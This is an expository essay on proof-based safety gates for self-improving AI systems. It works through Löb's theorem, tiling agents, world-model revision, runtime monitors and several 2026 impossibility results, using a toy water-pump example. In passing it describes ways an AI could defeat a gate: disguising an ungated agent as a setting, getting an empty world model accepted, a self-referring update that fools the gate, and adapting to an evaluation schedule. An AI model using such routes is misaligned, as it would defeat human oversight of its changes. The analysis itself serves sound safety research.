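The definition refers to itself, but only inside a quoted sentence. Arithmetic allows that kind of self-reference, and the sentence L in Löb's theorem uses it too. The town's gate now requires a proof of Safe(x) for a setting x and a proof of Gated(N) for an AI N. If N carries an exact copy of this gate, T can prove Gated(N) from the program text, without having to prove that T's theorems are true.

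People then supply the last step by the same kind of induction that covers a chain of upgraded checkers. They assume Con(T), and the engineers confirm by inspection that the town's own system is gated. If a gated AI switches on M, then T proves Gated(M). Gated(M) is Π<sub>1</sub>, because a program can check any particular step that M might take, so given Con(T), it is true. Every AI in the chain is therefore gated, and every setting that any of them adopts is safe in the world model. T still can't prove Safe(N), but the gate no longer requires that proof.

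The rule depends on a distinction between settings and AIs, and the 2013 walkthrough warns against treating changes to an agent differently from its other acts. An agent that is forbidden to change itself in some way could build an outside device that makes the change. Here, an AI might try to disguise an ungated agent as an elaborate pump setting. The disguised agent would then need a full proof of safety, so the disguise works only if the world model leaves out what the agent will do.

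### A comparison that accepts everything

Engineers might prefer to ask for a proof that the new system is at least as safe as the present one. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a toy model in which this requirement fails completely, even though it sounds stricter than Gated(N).

A program X is either offered chocolate or given the source code of a program Y and asked whether to accept Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor they accept says yes, and so on. A program that accepts Y only when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner refuses to accept itself, just as the town's gate refuses N.

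Now let X accept Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves φ, the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If φ has a proof, X accepts Y. Since a winner accepts only winners, it follows that if X is a winner, so is Y, which is φ. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ itself, whatever Y is. X therefore accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate. A gate could fail in the same way if it required only a proof that "if this system is safe, so is the new one", where a system's safety includes that of the AIs it approves.

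Counting the steps a program takes to lose repairs the rule. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, and in two if it accepts a program that says no. X now accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either. When X accepts Y, it follows only that if X can't lose in n + 1 steps, Y can't lose in n. That is one step short of what Löb's theorem would need. The new X accepts itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves will win. The proof that X wins assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, but X never has to prove this.

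A correspondent named Wei suggested a rule closer to Gated(N), in which X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y outputs yes for chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept.

James Payor worked out a rule in 2025 that is closer still. Under it, a program is good if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. Payor's program accepts itself, but it refuses a program that will accept a successor after finding only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To accept that program, Payor's program would have to infer "there is a proof" from "there is a proof that there is a proof", which is another instance of the soundness schema. Payor calls the approach brittle for such reasons. In the valley, this means each AI must give the gate an actual proof about its successor.

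The simplest way to satisfy Gated(N) is to carry a character-for-character copy of the gate. Tiling researchers tend to regard it as cheating when an agent copies its whole self, because such an agent would reject a successor that differed by one character. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes an agent that seemed to solve the problem but was only copying itself in a roundabout way. The paper treats this as unsatisfactory but identifies no principle that would rule it out. Copying seems less objectionable here because only the gate has to stay the same, while the proposer can be completely different.

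### What can never improve

The reader who suggested the 2013 rule also named its main drawback, that the agents could never improve their fundamental logic, and asked whether this was too severe.

Limiting every gate in the chain to T-proofs is less severe than it sounds, because the proposer may reason in any logic, use axioms that nobody else accepts and guess, as long as it ends up with a T-proof. The gate's code can also get faster if every certificate still expands into a T-proof. But some safe outputs will never be approved. One example is the setting "switch at 50, but leave the pump off for good if a computer search finds a contradiction in T", which is safe exactly if T is consistent. No gate in the chain will ever release this setting, even though everyone who relies on the gate believes that T is consistent.

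Nobody needs that setting, and if T is as strong as ordinary set theory, it can prove most engineering claims that people know how to prove. A fixed logic is therefore probably a minor drawback for pumps. The rule also fixes the meaning of Safe(x), including the world model, which is more serious. If new houses in the valley raise the draw above 6, N's gate and all the gates descended from it will keep using the old figures to approve settings until somebody finds and updates each one.

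In 2024, when Demski was looking for collaborators on tiling research, a commenter made a similar proposal to keep one level fixed. The commenter agreed that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI it trains become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to argue that the AI would end up with good properties.

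Demski, who by then preferred probabilistic results to the Löbian approach, asked how anyone could be confident that such a system was not rewriting itself completely. He argued that if people don't know what algorithm the training has produced, they can't rule out agents inside it that have their own views on self-improvement. He added that they can't rely on what the system would eventually converge to either, because useful learning systems take too long to converge. The commenter replied that a good guarantee for the whole system would imply that any such agents were contained.

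Demski's objection is strong against a fixed learning algorithm, because the algorithm produces a trained AI that acts in the world and whose workings may be unknown. It is weaker against a fixed gate, because an agent hidden inside the AI still has to submit its plans with proofs. That protection lasts only while the gate stays intact. The town's gate runs on separate hardware that engineers can inspect, but N's gate is built into N. A proof of Gated(N) therefore has to cover the machine as well as the program, and show that N cannot rewire its own connection to the pump.

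## What must be proved again when the world model is revised?

New houses have raised the town's highest draw from 6 cubic metres a minute to 7, so the engineers replace the world model, M, with a revised one, M′. Each certificate on file proves a sentence, Safe<sub>M</sub>(x), that contains M's figures. The gate now requires a proof of Safe<sub>M′</sub>(x), and a proof of the old sentence is not a proof of the new one. The verifier's result depends on the model as well as the policy, so it must be recalculated for the new model even if the policy stays the same.

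The engineers also have to recheck the setting that is already running before the gate can fall back on it, because its certificate is based on the outdated model.

### When the old proof still holds

Suppose the revision had instead narrowed the range, because better records showed that the draw always lies between 3 and 5. Everything that can happen in M′ could then also happen in M. The certificate shows that the tank stays within its limits whatever happens in M, so it also holds for M′.

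A revised model often describes the world in different terms, which makes it less direct to compare with the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues use the notion of a sound abstraction, which relates a detailed model to a simpler one by translating each detailed state into a simpler state. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the detailed model allows a step from one state to another, the simpler model allows a step from the translation of the first state to the translation of the second.

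For the setting "on below 50, off at 50 or above", three simple states are enough:

- **Low:** the volume is at least 44 but below 50, and the pump is on.
- **High:** the volume is between 50 and 56, and the pump is off.
- **Out:** the volume is anything else.

The old certificate shows that Low and High can lead to themselves and to each other, but never to Out. Suppose M′ adds seasons, with a draw of 4 to 6 in summer and 2 to 4 in winter. To translate a state of M′, we ignore the season and keep only the band that contains the volume. A summer minute that takes the tank from 52 to 46 becomes a step from High to Low, which the three-state model allows. Every other step of M′ that starts in Low or High also translates into an allowed step, so the tank never reaches Out.

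*Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (Ishibashi and Ogata, 2026) proves the general result by induction. If every starting state of the detailed model has a partner in the simpler one, and the simpler model can match every step of the detailed one, then every reachable state of the detailed model has a reachable partner. If all the partners are safe, and a safe partner guarantees a safe state, then the detailed model is safe. The paper uses this result to verify a communication protocol with too many states to check one by one, through two simpler protocols. This relation between models can be chained, so engineers can refine a world model many times and keep the first certificate, as long as each version is related in this way to the one before.

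T can prove that M′ fits inside M without using any instance of the soundness schema, because the claim is about two mathematical objects. A single such proof extends every existing certificate to M′.

Claims that something *can* happen do not carry over in this way. The theorem in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) covers only properties of all possible paths. In M, for example, the tank can gain 60 cubic metres in ten minutes if the town draws only 2 a minute. If M′ raises the lowest draw to 3, the tank can gain at most 50. A rescue plan that relied on the lower draw would need a new proof, even though M′ allows no behaviour that M ruled out.

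### When the certificate lapses

If M′ allows something that M did not, the old proof may not cover it. The setting may still be safe, but somebody has to show that it is.

| Draw in M′ | Range of the volume when the pump switches at 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 45 to 55 | The old certificate carries over |
| 2 to 7 | 43 to 56 | The setting is safe but needs a new proof |
| 2 to 9 | No lower limit | The setting is unsafe, and so is every other |

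With a draw of 7, the volume can fall to 43, which is outside the range in the old proof but well within the specification. A steady draw of 9 empties the tank whatever the setting, because the pump delivers only 8.

Engineers can save work by proving a more general result at the start. Let d be the highest draw. For any d from 2 to 8, the volume stays between 50 − d and 56, by the same argument as before. When the houses go up, the engineers only have to change d from 6 to 7. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, automate changes of this kind. Their "verification-preserving model updates" take a model and its proof and return a new model with a new proof. One update replaces unknown values with measured ones. Another adds random disturbances and adjusts both the controller and the proof to handle them.

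Engineers can also make M wide from the beginning. If M allows draws up to 8, the safe switching points run from 18 to 84 instead of 16 to 84, which rules out only two more settings. If M allows a steady draw of 9, the gate rejects everything.

These methods need a model whose contents people can read. When the world model is a neural network, further training can change its predictions in unintended places. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have measured how much such models forget during updates, but mostly by their performance on tasks. Good performance after an update does not show that previously safe behaviour is still safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly notes that when a robot carries a skill into new conditions, the evidence of safety does not automatically transfer with it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes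 an update that rescales a robot's actions, after which engineers would have to recheck any safety limit stated on the old scale.

### How fast confidence runs out

A proof about M′ applies to the real world only to the extent that M′ is accurate. The discount for model error, (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, comes from multiplying the chances that the model is right at each of n steps. Here ε is the highest chance that it goes wrong at the next step, given that it has been right so far.

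With ε = 0.001, this gives about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. At one step a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours. Halving ε raises the 1,000-step figure to 0.61, and raising it to 0.99 requires an ε of about 0.00001.

The condition "given that it has been right so far" matters because, if we know only that each step has an overall error chance of 0.001, the errors might all fall on different runs. The guaranteed figure is then 1 − nε, which is 0.9 for 100 steps and zero for 1,000. Both formulas are pessimistic, though, because they treat every error as a disaster. An unexpected draw of 7 contradicts the old model but leaves the tank at a harmless 43.

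Testing can support a value for ε, but slowly. If the chance of error is the same at every step, it takes about 3,000 steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.001. The count starts again after a revision, because data the engineers used to build M′ cannot independently test it. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that a good fit to past data is no direct evidence about changed conditions.

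### One good revision and all future revisions

Whether M′ fits the town is an empirical question. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, say that a safety proof reduces the correctness of a system to the question "did we build the right model?" Löb's theorem has no bearing on that question, because even an engineer who could prove every truth of arithmetic would still have to measure the draw.

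A proof that M′ fits inside M is also not enough for the gate to accept the revision. The proof keeps the old certificates valid, but the gate will judge new outputs by M′ alone, and more of them will pass under a narrower model. In the extreme case, M′ allows no behaviour at all. It then fits inside any model, and every setting counts as "safe" because M′ contains nothing that could go wrong. An AI that could get this model accepted could then switch the pump at 88. A revision therefore needs new proofs if it widens the model and evidence from the world if it narrows it.

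It is much harder to guarantee in advance that *all* future revisions will be good. The upgraded proof checkers had a fixed standard because every claim about them referred to T. World models have to match the town, and T contains no description of the town to check them against. If a learning system makes the revisions, nobody can list them beforehand without having its data and doing its learning. By the Vingean principle, people who rely on a learner smarter than themselves cannot predict its revisions in detail, so they need a general reason to trust how it learns. The problem of Vingean reflection therefore arises again, even if the proof checker never changes.

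Fulton and Platzer give an example of such a general reason. Their learner starts with a finite set of models, each with a proven safe controller. It takes only actions that are safe in every model still in the set, and it removes a model when an observation contradicts it. They prove that if the set contains an accurate model at the start, the system never becomes unsafe. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set and every action is safe according to it. This holds whatever the learner observes, so nobody has to predict which models it will drop. In a simulation of cars keeping their distance from the car ahead, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method caused 204 over 1,000 training runs.

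This approach can still fail if the starting set of models leaves out the true one. Suppose the town installs a new pump, and the engineers believe it delivers either 8 or 12 cubic metres a minute. At 12, the tank can gain 10 in a minute, so the learner uses only switching points from 16 to 80. The tank then gains 4 in a minute with the pump on, which is impossible at 12, so the learner drops that model and allows settings up to 84. But the pump actually delivers 10, so with the switch at 84, the tank can go from 83 to 91 in one quiet minute and break the specification.

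That minute also contradicts the remaining model, which leaves the set empty. In Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm, an action is available if it is safe in every remaining model, so with no models left, every action is available. Their theorem rules this out by assuming the set contains an accurate model, but a real system would need a separate rule to stop when no models remain.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes certificates that update as an agent revises its model. A warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe because the robot has never seen forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The proposal is still a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that existing methods with such guarantees need a lot of data and do not scale to general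 settings. It would also give up the main feature of guaranteed-safe AI, its external verifier. The verifier would be "no longer an external auditor but a co-evolving module", so people would have to trust a verifier that changes with the AI.

### Auditors, monitors and backups

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several safeguards against a bad model. At level 2 on their scale of world models, people test a machine-learned model by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. This could catch a learner that has missed something well known, but would help little with a real discovery. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model completely. They can find a wrong assumption, but not an effect that none of them has heard of, and they have to look again after every revision. At level 4, people prove that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws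 of physics. News about the town would then rarely make a certificate lapse, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computations to be immense.

**Monitoring** compares the model's predictions with what happens. Mitsch and Platzer derive monitors from the verified model and prove that the monitors are correct. For the pump, the monitor raises an alarm if the volume changes in a way M does not allow, such as a loss of more than 6 in a minute with the pump off. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) combines a monitor with an abstraction for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Ishii proved safety for a simplified vehicle that may choose any steering and acceleration within certain limits, then checked recordings of the actual controller in two simulators against those limits. A different controller that stayed within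 those limits would need no new safety proof. But the recordings show only what the controller did on those runs.

Imprecise sensors make monitors less sensitive. If the gauge can be off by 1 in either direction, the difference between two readings can be off by 2. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must accept an apparent loss of 8, so it may miss a draw of 7. Comparing readings over a longer period would reveal the extra draw, but it would take longer to do so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways for monitors to fail, including outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts.

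Even a correct alarm can come too late. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a monitor catches a bad command before it takes effect, a backup can replace the command and keep the system safe. But when the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only afterwards. Their theorem for this case guarantees safety if the backup takes over at the start of the step that went wrong, which has already passed when the alarm sounds. When the main burst, for example, the tank had fallen from 50 to 30 before an alarm could sound, and turning on the pump was not enough to save it. The backup would need a valve that shuts off the broken main.

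**A backup controller** can be much simpler than the AI it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The pump's backup could follow the rule "on below 80, off at 80 or above" and guarantee only that the tank never overflows, not that it never runs dry. Since the pump adds at most 8 in a minute, the volume stays below 88 however much the town draws. Revising the model of the town's draw therefore cannot invalidate the proof, though a stronger pump or a faulty gauge could still break the guarantee.

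*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents working on engineering designs and simulations over long periods may have no single safe backup controller to switch to. If an agent revises a bridge design and other teams base their work on the new version, restoring the old version could make their work inconsistent with the design. The engineers would have to find everything that depends on the faulty model and check it again.

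## What limits have been proved for gates on self-improving systems?

The town's gate refuses an exact copy of itself, although the copy is as safe as the original. A gate on a self-improving system can err by admitting a bad change or by refusing a good one. Refusing a good change makes the system somewhat less useful, but admitting a bad one may disable the gate itself. Five papers from 2026 prove limits on such gates, and some of them draw sweeping conclusions. Most of the theorems show only that a gate that admits no bad changes must refuse some good ones. A gate could also keep out every bad change by refusing all changes, so the practical question is how many good ones it has to refuse.

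### Judging a change by its score

Suppose the town's engineers score each proposed pump controller by running it in a simulator for a day, instead of asking for a proof. Luck affects the scores, so those of unsafe controllers follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of safe controllers follow one with an average of 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the gate accepts scores above 2.33, it lets through 1% of the unsafe controllers and 9% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold to 4.75 lets through only one in a million unsafe controllers, but also only 87 in a million safe ones.

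Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how such a gate performs over an endless series of changes. Let u<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and s<sub>n</sub> the chance if it is safe. The gate should meet two conditions:

- **The sum u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + … is finite.** If no single u<sub>n</sub> equals 1, there is then a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
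- **The sum s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … is infinite.** Otherwise the gate almost certainly stops accepting changes at some point, even if all of them are safe.

Scrivens's main theorem applies when unsafe changes can produce any range of scores on the gate's measurements that safe changes can. Under this condition, if u<sub>n</sub> shrinks at least as fast as c/n<sup>p</sup>, for some constant c and some p greater than 1, the sum of the s<sub>n</sub> is finite.

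To see why, take the ratio between how often safe changes and unsafe changes get a particular score. We can calculate s<sub>n</sub> by averaging this ratio over the unsafe changes, counting 0 for every score the gate rejects. If the gate accepts very few unsafe changes, nearly all the terms in this average are 0. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, then gives

s<sub>n</sub> ≤ C · u<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>,

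where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap but not on the gate, and β is less than 1. In the simulator example, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. Suppose u<sub>n</sub> is 1% at the first change and 1% divided by n² at the nth. These risks add up to less than 2%. But s<sub>n</sub> is then at most 0.127/n<sup>4/3</sup>, and these chances add up to less than 0.5. On average, the gate would accept less than one safe change in its entire existence.

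Scrivens concedes an exception when u<sub>n</sub> shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n(ln n)²). The risks still have a finite sum, but a gate that judges by scores can meet both conditions, and with the bell curves above it does. So it isn't strictly impossible for a statistical gate to keep improving a system at bounded risk.

A limit on finite series of changes has no such exception. Suppose the engineers will tolerate one accepted change, on average, if every proposal is unsafe. The best a score-based gate can do is spread this risk evenly over all the proposals. If every proposal is in fact safe, it accepts the following numbers on average:

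| Proposals | Best score-based gate | A gate that accepts half of all safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

Scrivens presents the difference between 87 and 500,000 as the advantage of proof over statistics. The 87 follows from the bell curves, but the 500,000 assumes that a proof-based gate accepts half of all safe changes. The bell curves may overstate how well a statistical gate can do, though. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the averages for safe and unsafe changes in three physical systems were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With that gap, the same formula allows fewer than two acceptances in a million.

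### A safe region around a safe system

The proof-based alternative starts from one system that people have already verified. The pump setting of 50 keeps the tank at least 34 cubic metres from either limit, and moving the setting by 1 reduces that margin by 1. Every setting within 34 of 50, from 16 to 84, is therefore safe.

Scrivens applies this reasoning to the parameters of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the verified network has a safety margin m, and that moving the parameters a distance d changes its behaviour by at most L·d. Then every network within a distance of m/L is safe, and the gate only has to measure how far a new network is from the verified one. It never accepts an unsafe change, and it can accept a constant share of the safe ones indefinitely, so it meets both conditions.

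Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, of which 147,456 could change. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the region passed, and 8 of 100 outside it failed. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes. But Scrivens had estimated L by trying random changes and multiplying the result by a safety factor of five, which doesn't prove that the region was safe. Fifty passes alone are compatible with a failure rate of around 6%.

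When Scrivens calculates L from a formula instead, the regions become tiny. Only about three and a half training steps fit inside the region for GPT-2, and about two for a model with 7 billion parameters. The gate can keep accepting changes forever, but they can't take the network outside the region unless someone verifies a new starting point. The second condition is about the number of accepted changes, not how much they improve anything.

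The contrast between "classifying" and "verifying" is also less sharp than Scrivens makes it. A gate that measures a distance and answers yes or no is a classifier too. The theorem assumes that every region the gate can distinguish contains unsafe networks, so it doesn't apply to this gate, which measures the parameters themselves, where some regions contain none. A trained classifier that took the parameters as input could in principle learn the same safe region, although nobody would have reason to trust it without a proof. Scrivens's advice to build gates on verification is good, but the theorem still allows some learned gates. It rules out only gates whose measurements never separate any group of safe changes from all the unsafe ones, as was the case with the day in the simulator.

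### An update that does the opposite

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider gates that may read a program's entire code and reason about it in any way they like. The gate receives an old program and a proposed new one, and it must always reach a verdict. Their simplest score is 1 if a program, run on a fixed input, eventually prints 1, and 0 if it prints something else or never finishes. A perfect gate would accept exactly the changes that raise the score. No such gate exists, because anyone who knows its code can write an update that defeats it:

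1. The old program prints 0, so its score is 0.
2. The new program contains the gate's code and a description of its own text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.
3. The new program runs the gate's code on the proposal to replace the old program with itself.
4. If the verdict is "accept", it prints 0. If the verdict is "reject", it prints 1.

The update is better than the old program if and only if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem and two others in Lean.

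A gate can fail even if it only has to pick out one improvement from any list that contains one. An opponent can fill the list with copies of the old program and one new program, which prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate that flips coins gave the right verdict with probability at least two thirds on every input, a program could simulate all its possible coin flips, take the majority verdict and so become a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad update harder to write, but the update still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that must halt.

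The theorem shows less than Moser and colleagues suggest when they present it as a precise version of the common belief that hacking becomes unavoidable once an AI can model the gate. A gate that rejects whenever it is unsure rejects the update in the theorem, so it loses one improvement but admits nothing bad.

The theorem also assumes that the gate decides without outside help. If people know that the old program fails, any improvement on it has a simple certificate, the record of the run in which the new program prints 1. A gate that checks such records always finishes and accepts every improvement that comes with its record. The trick in step 3 no longer works, because the verdict depends on which certificate arrives with the update. The new program could search for an acceptable certificate instead, but if it prints 1 only after the search fails, it will search forever and print nothing.

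Moser and colleagues are still right that a gate based on proofs in a fixed theory misses infinitely many improvements. With this score, though, every missed improvement replaces an old program that runs forever, but no one can prove that it does.

### A rising score and a worse program

A perfect gate becomes possible if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. The gate receives a finite list of candidates, runs each up to the limit, and returns the first that beats the old program. The self-referring update would have to run this whole procedure inside itself, which takes longer than the limit, so it scores 0.

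Moser and colleagues then show how this guarantee can mislead people. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to meet any deadline. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. An update makes one task fast and breaks another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, and the program has lost half of its abilities even though the gate approved every update correctly by its own standard.

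In this example, the gate admits bad changes because of what it measures, without any self-reference or opponent. A proof-based gate with the same specification would have approved the same five updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow successes that the updates destroyed. They leave open how much damage an AI could do between these longer evaluations if it adapted to their schedule.

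### The safe programs that certificates miss

A record of a run can show success on the score that Moser and colleagues use, because success there is something a program does. It can't show that a program never does something, which is what safety usually means. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies gates that accept a program only with a machine-checkable certificate. In this setting, the program may run forever, and one command is forbidden.

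If a program is unsafe, running it for long enough reveals the forbidden command, so every unsafe program has a certificate of its unsafety. But some safe programs have no certificate of their safety. For any computation, we can write a program that carries it out and gives the forbidden command if it ends, so the program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. If every safe program had a certificate, we could find out whether a given computation ends by running it while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, since either the computation would end or we would find the certificate. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all computations.

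Pérez-Acle gives a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and issues the forbidden command if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but a certificate of its safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture.

A gate with sound safety certificates can fail to accept even a short, safe program. One example is a self-referring program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and gives the forbidden command if it finds one. If the gate's certificates are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is therefore safe, but the gate will never accept it because it has no certificate. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple checkers, which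 were between 64 and 409 characters long, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

For a gate that checks proofs in T, this program is like the pump setting that searches for a contradiction in T. The program's safety follows from Con(T), which people who rely on the gate already believe. Adding Con(T) as an axiom would let the gate accept the program, but the stronger theory could not prove another program of the same kind safe.

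A time limit also makes a perfect gate possible here, but the gate is slow. A program can run the checker's code on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, if it has time left. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend roughly the entire time limit on some of them, which is about as long as running them in a sandbox would take. This limit applies to checkers that work without certificates. It is an open question in complexity theory whether every case could have a short certificate that is quick to check.

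The conclusion in Pérez-Acle's title follows from the theorems, and the paper denies that gates are hopeless. Its advice on writing rules is less convincing. It recommends requirements that a finite record can confirm, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. But the paper also proves that once such a requirement is met, nothing the program does later can break it, so a controller could publish its statement, fully satisfying the rule, and then empty the tank.

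### Compliant and complicated

A much stronger claim appears in Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one text x. The theorem states that, if T proves only truths, then for every sufficiently large n it contains no proof of

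"x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If T did prove such a statement, a short program could go through all the proofs in T, stop at the first one that ends in a statement of this form, and print its x. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus enough bits to write down n, which is 40 bits when n is a trillion. So a short program would print x, although T has proved that no short program does.

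The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. It rules out proofs that x both complies and exceeds that complexity, and the difficulty comes entirely from the complexity claim. It may be easy to prove in T that x complies.

For example, let x be a year of minute-by-minute readings from the town's tank, with a policy that every reading must be between 10 and 90. The readings contain a lot of random noise, so their complexity is high. A program can still check all 525,600 of them in a moment, and its calculation becomes a proof in T. T cannot prove that no short program prints the readings, but checking the policy doesn't require that proof.

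Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case instead of relying on a universal verifier. The pump's gate does this, but the recommendation conflicts with the paper's conclusion, because if some compliant case had no proof in T, nobody could attach one to it.

Some true claims about safety have no proof in T, as Gödel's theorem and the self-referring program show. They lack a proof because they are about endless behaviour. A complicated output alone does not make a safety claim unprovable.

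### Supervisors for the supervisors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, published in June, reaches the broadest conclusion. It considers a fixed rule that repeatedly turns programs into new programs. The rule is "disruptive", which means among other things that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next step will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof shows that this question falls under Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all programs.

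People might have a second AI check the first, a third check the second, and so on. The paper assumes that every supervisor is itself a general AI that modifies itself disruptively, which means the same theorem applies to each one. However many supervisors there are, nobody has certified that the top one will keep working correctly, so every certificate below it depends on an unchecked assumption.

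The argument is valid, but a proof checker doesn't satisfy its assumptions. The pump's checker never modifies itself, and when engineers replace it, they can require a proof that the new one accepts only what the old logic proves. People still have to accept the checker and its axioms without a further certificate, which limits how "unconditional" any certificate can be. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI never promised to remove this limit.

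The paper argues that a supervisor can't be a simple program, because a simple supervisor can examine an AI's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and an AI can behave well on those and badly on all the others. This is a fair objection to testing, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which checks an argument about the code. A finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs, as the pump's first certificate covers every future minute.

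A further conclusion is that an AI can have certified lasting safety only if it has stopped changing in any way that affects what it does. This confuses a method that works for all programs with a proof about one of them. Take the following rule for updating the pump's controller once a week:

- If the switching point is the same on weekdays and weekends, raise it by 1, and go back to 16 after 84.
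- If the two differ, set both to 88.

The rule turns some safe controllers into unsafe ones. When controllers can be arbitrary programs, the rule is disruptive in the paper's sense, so no algorithm can predict its effect on all of them. But if a controller starts at 50 every day of the week, the rule keeps changing it forever, and a short induction still proves that every version is safe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that the theorem stops applying if the AI may change itself only in a few fixed ways. A gate can also avoid the theorem by rejecting every change that comes without a proof, so it doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary change will do.

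### How much does a sound gate have to refuse?

A gate only has to accept the safe programs people require, not every safe program. Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition under which this is possible. A gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every required program and no unsafe one if and only if some set contains all the required programs, contains no unsafe ones, and has a membership test that always finishes. For the pump, the range check from 16 to 84 is such a test.

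How many other safe programs such a gate turns away depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest possible rule on every toy machine of a certain type. The rule accepts a program only if the forbidden command appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Better methods turn away far fewer safe programs when the programs are simple. In another toy language, methods that never gave a wrong verdict classified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions as safe or unsafe.

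Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to see how often the theoretical obstacle matters. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe, and most of these gave the forbidden command within a few steps. Watching the longest programs for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. These results are encouraging for programs that are unsafe by accident, but they are little evidence about an AI that searches for whatever the gate will accept, because such an AI can delay the forbidden command for any number of steps.

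An AI can also make its programs easier for the gate to check. For example, the gate can't accept the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture as written, but the AI can submit the same program inside a wrapper that blocks the forbidden command. The wrapped program is easy to prove safe. If the original is safe, the wrapper never acts, and the two programs behave identically. This works for every safe program in Pérez-Acle's setting, including the self-referring one. The gate rejects infinitely many safe programs, but for each of them it can accept an equivalent that runs slightly slower.

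Pérez-Acle counts such a wrapper as a change to the program rather than a judgment about it. The distinction matters for the theorem, but people who only want the program's work done are no worse off.

Outside a toy setting, wrappers preserve less usefulness, because the harm is seldom a single command that can be blocked. Whether a pump setting of 86 makes the tank overflow depends on how much water the town draws, so a wrapper for the pump needs a world model and a safe setting to fall back on. A wrapper that allows only settings from 16 to 84 also blocks 86 on market days, when it is safe. A gate with a better model of market days could accept that setting, so the usefulness the town loses depends more on the gate's model of the water supply than on any of these theorems.

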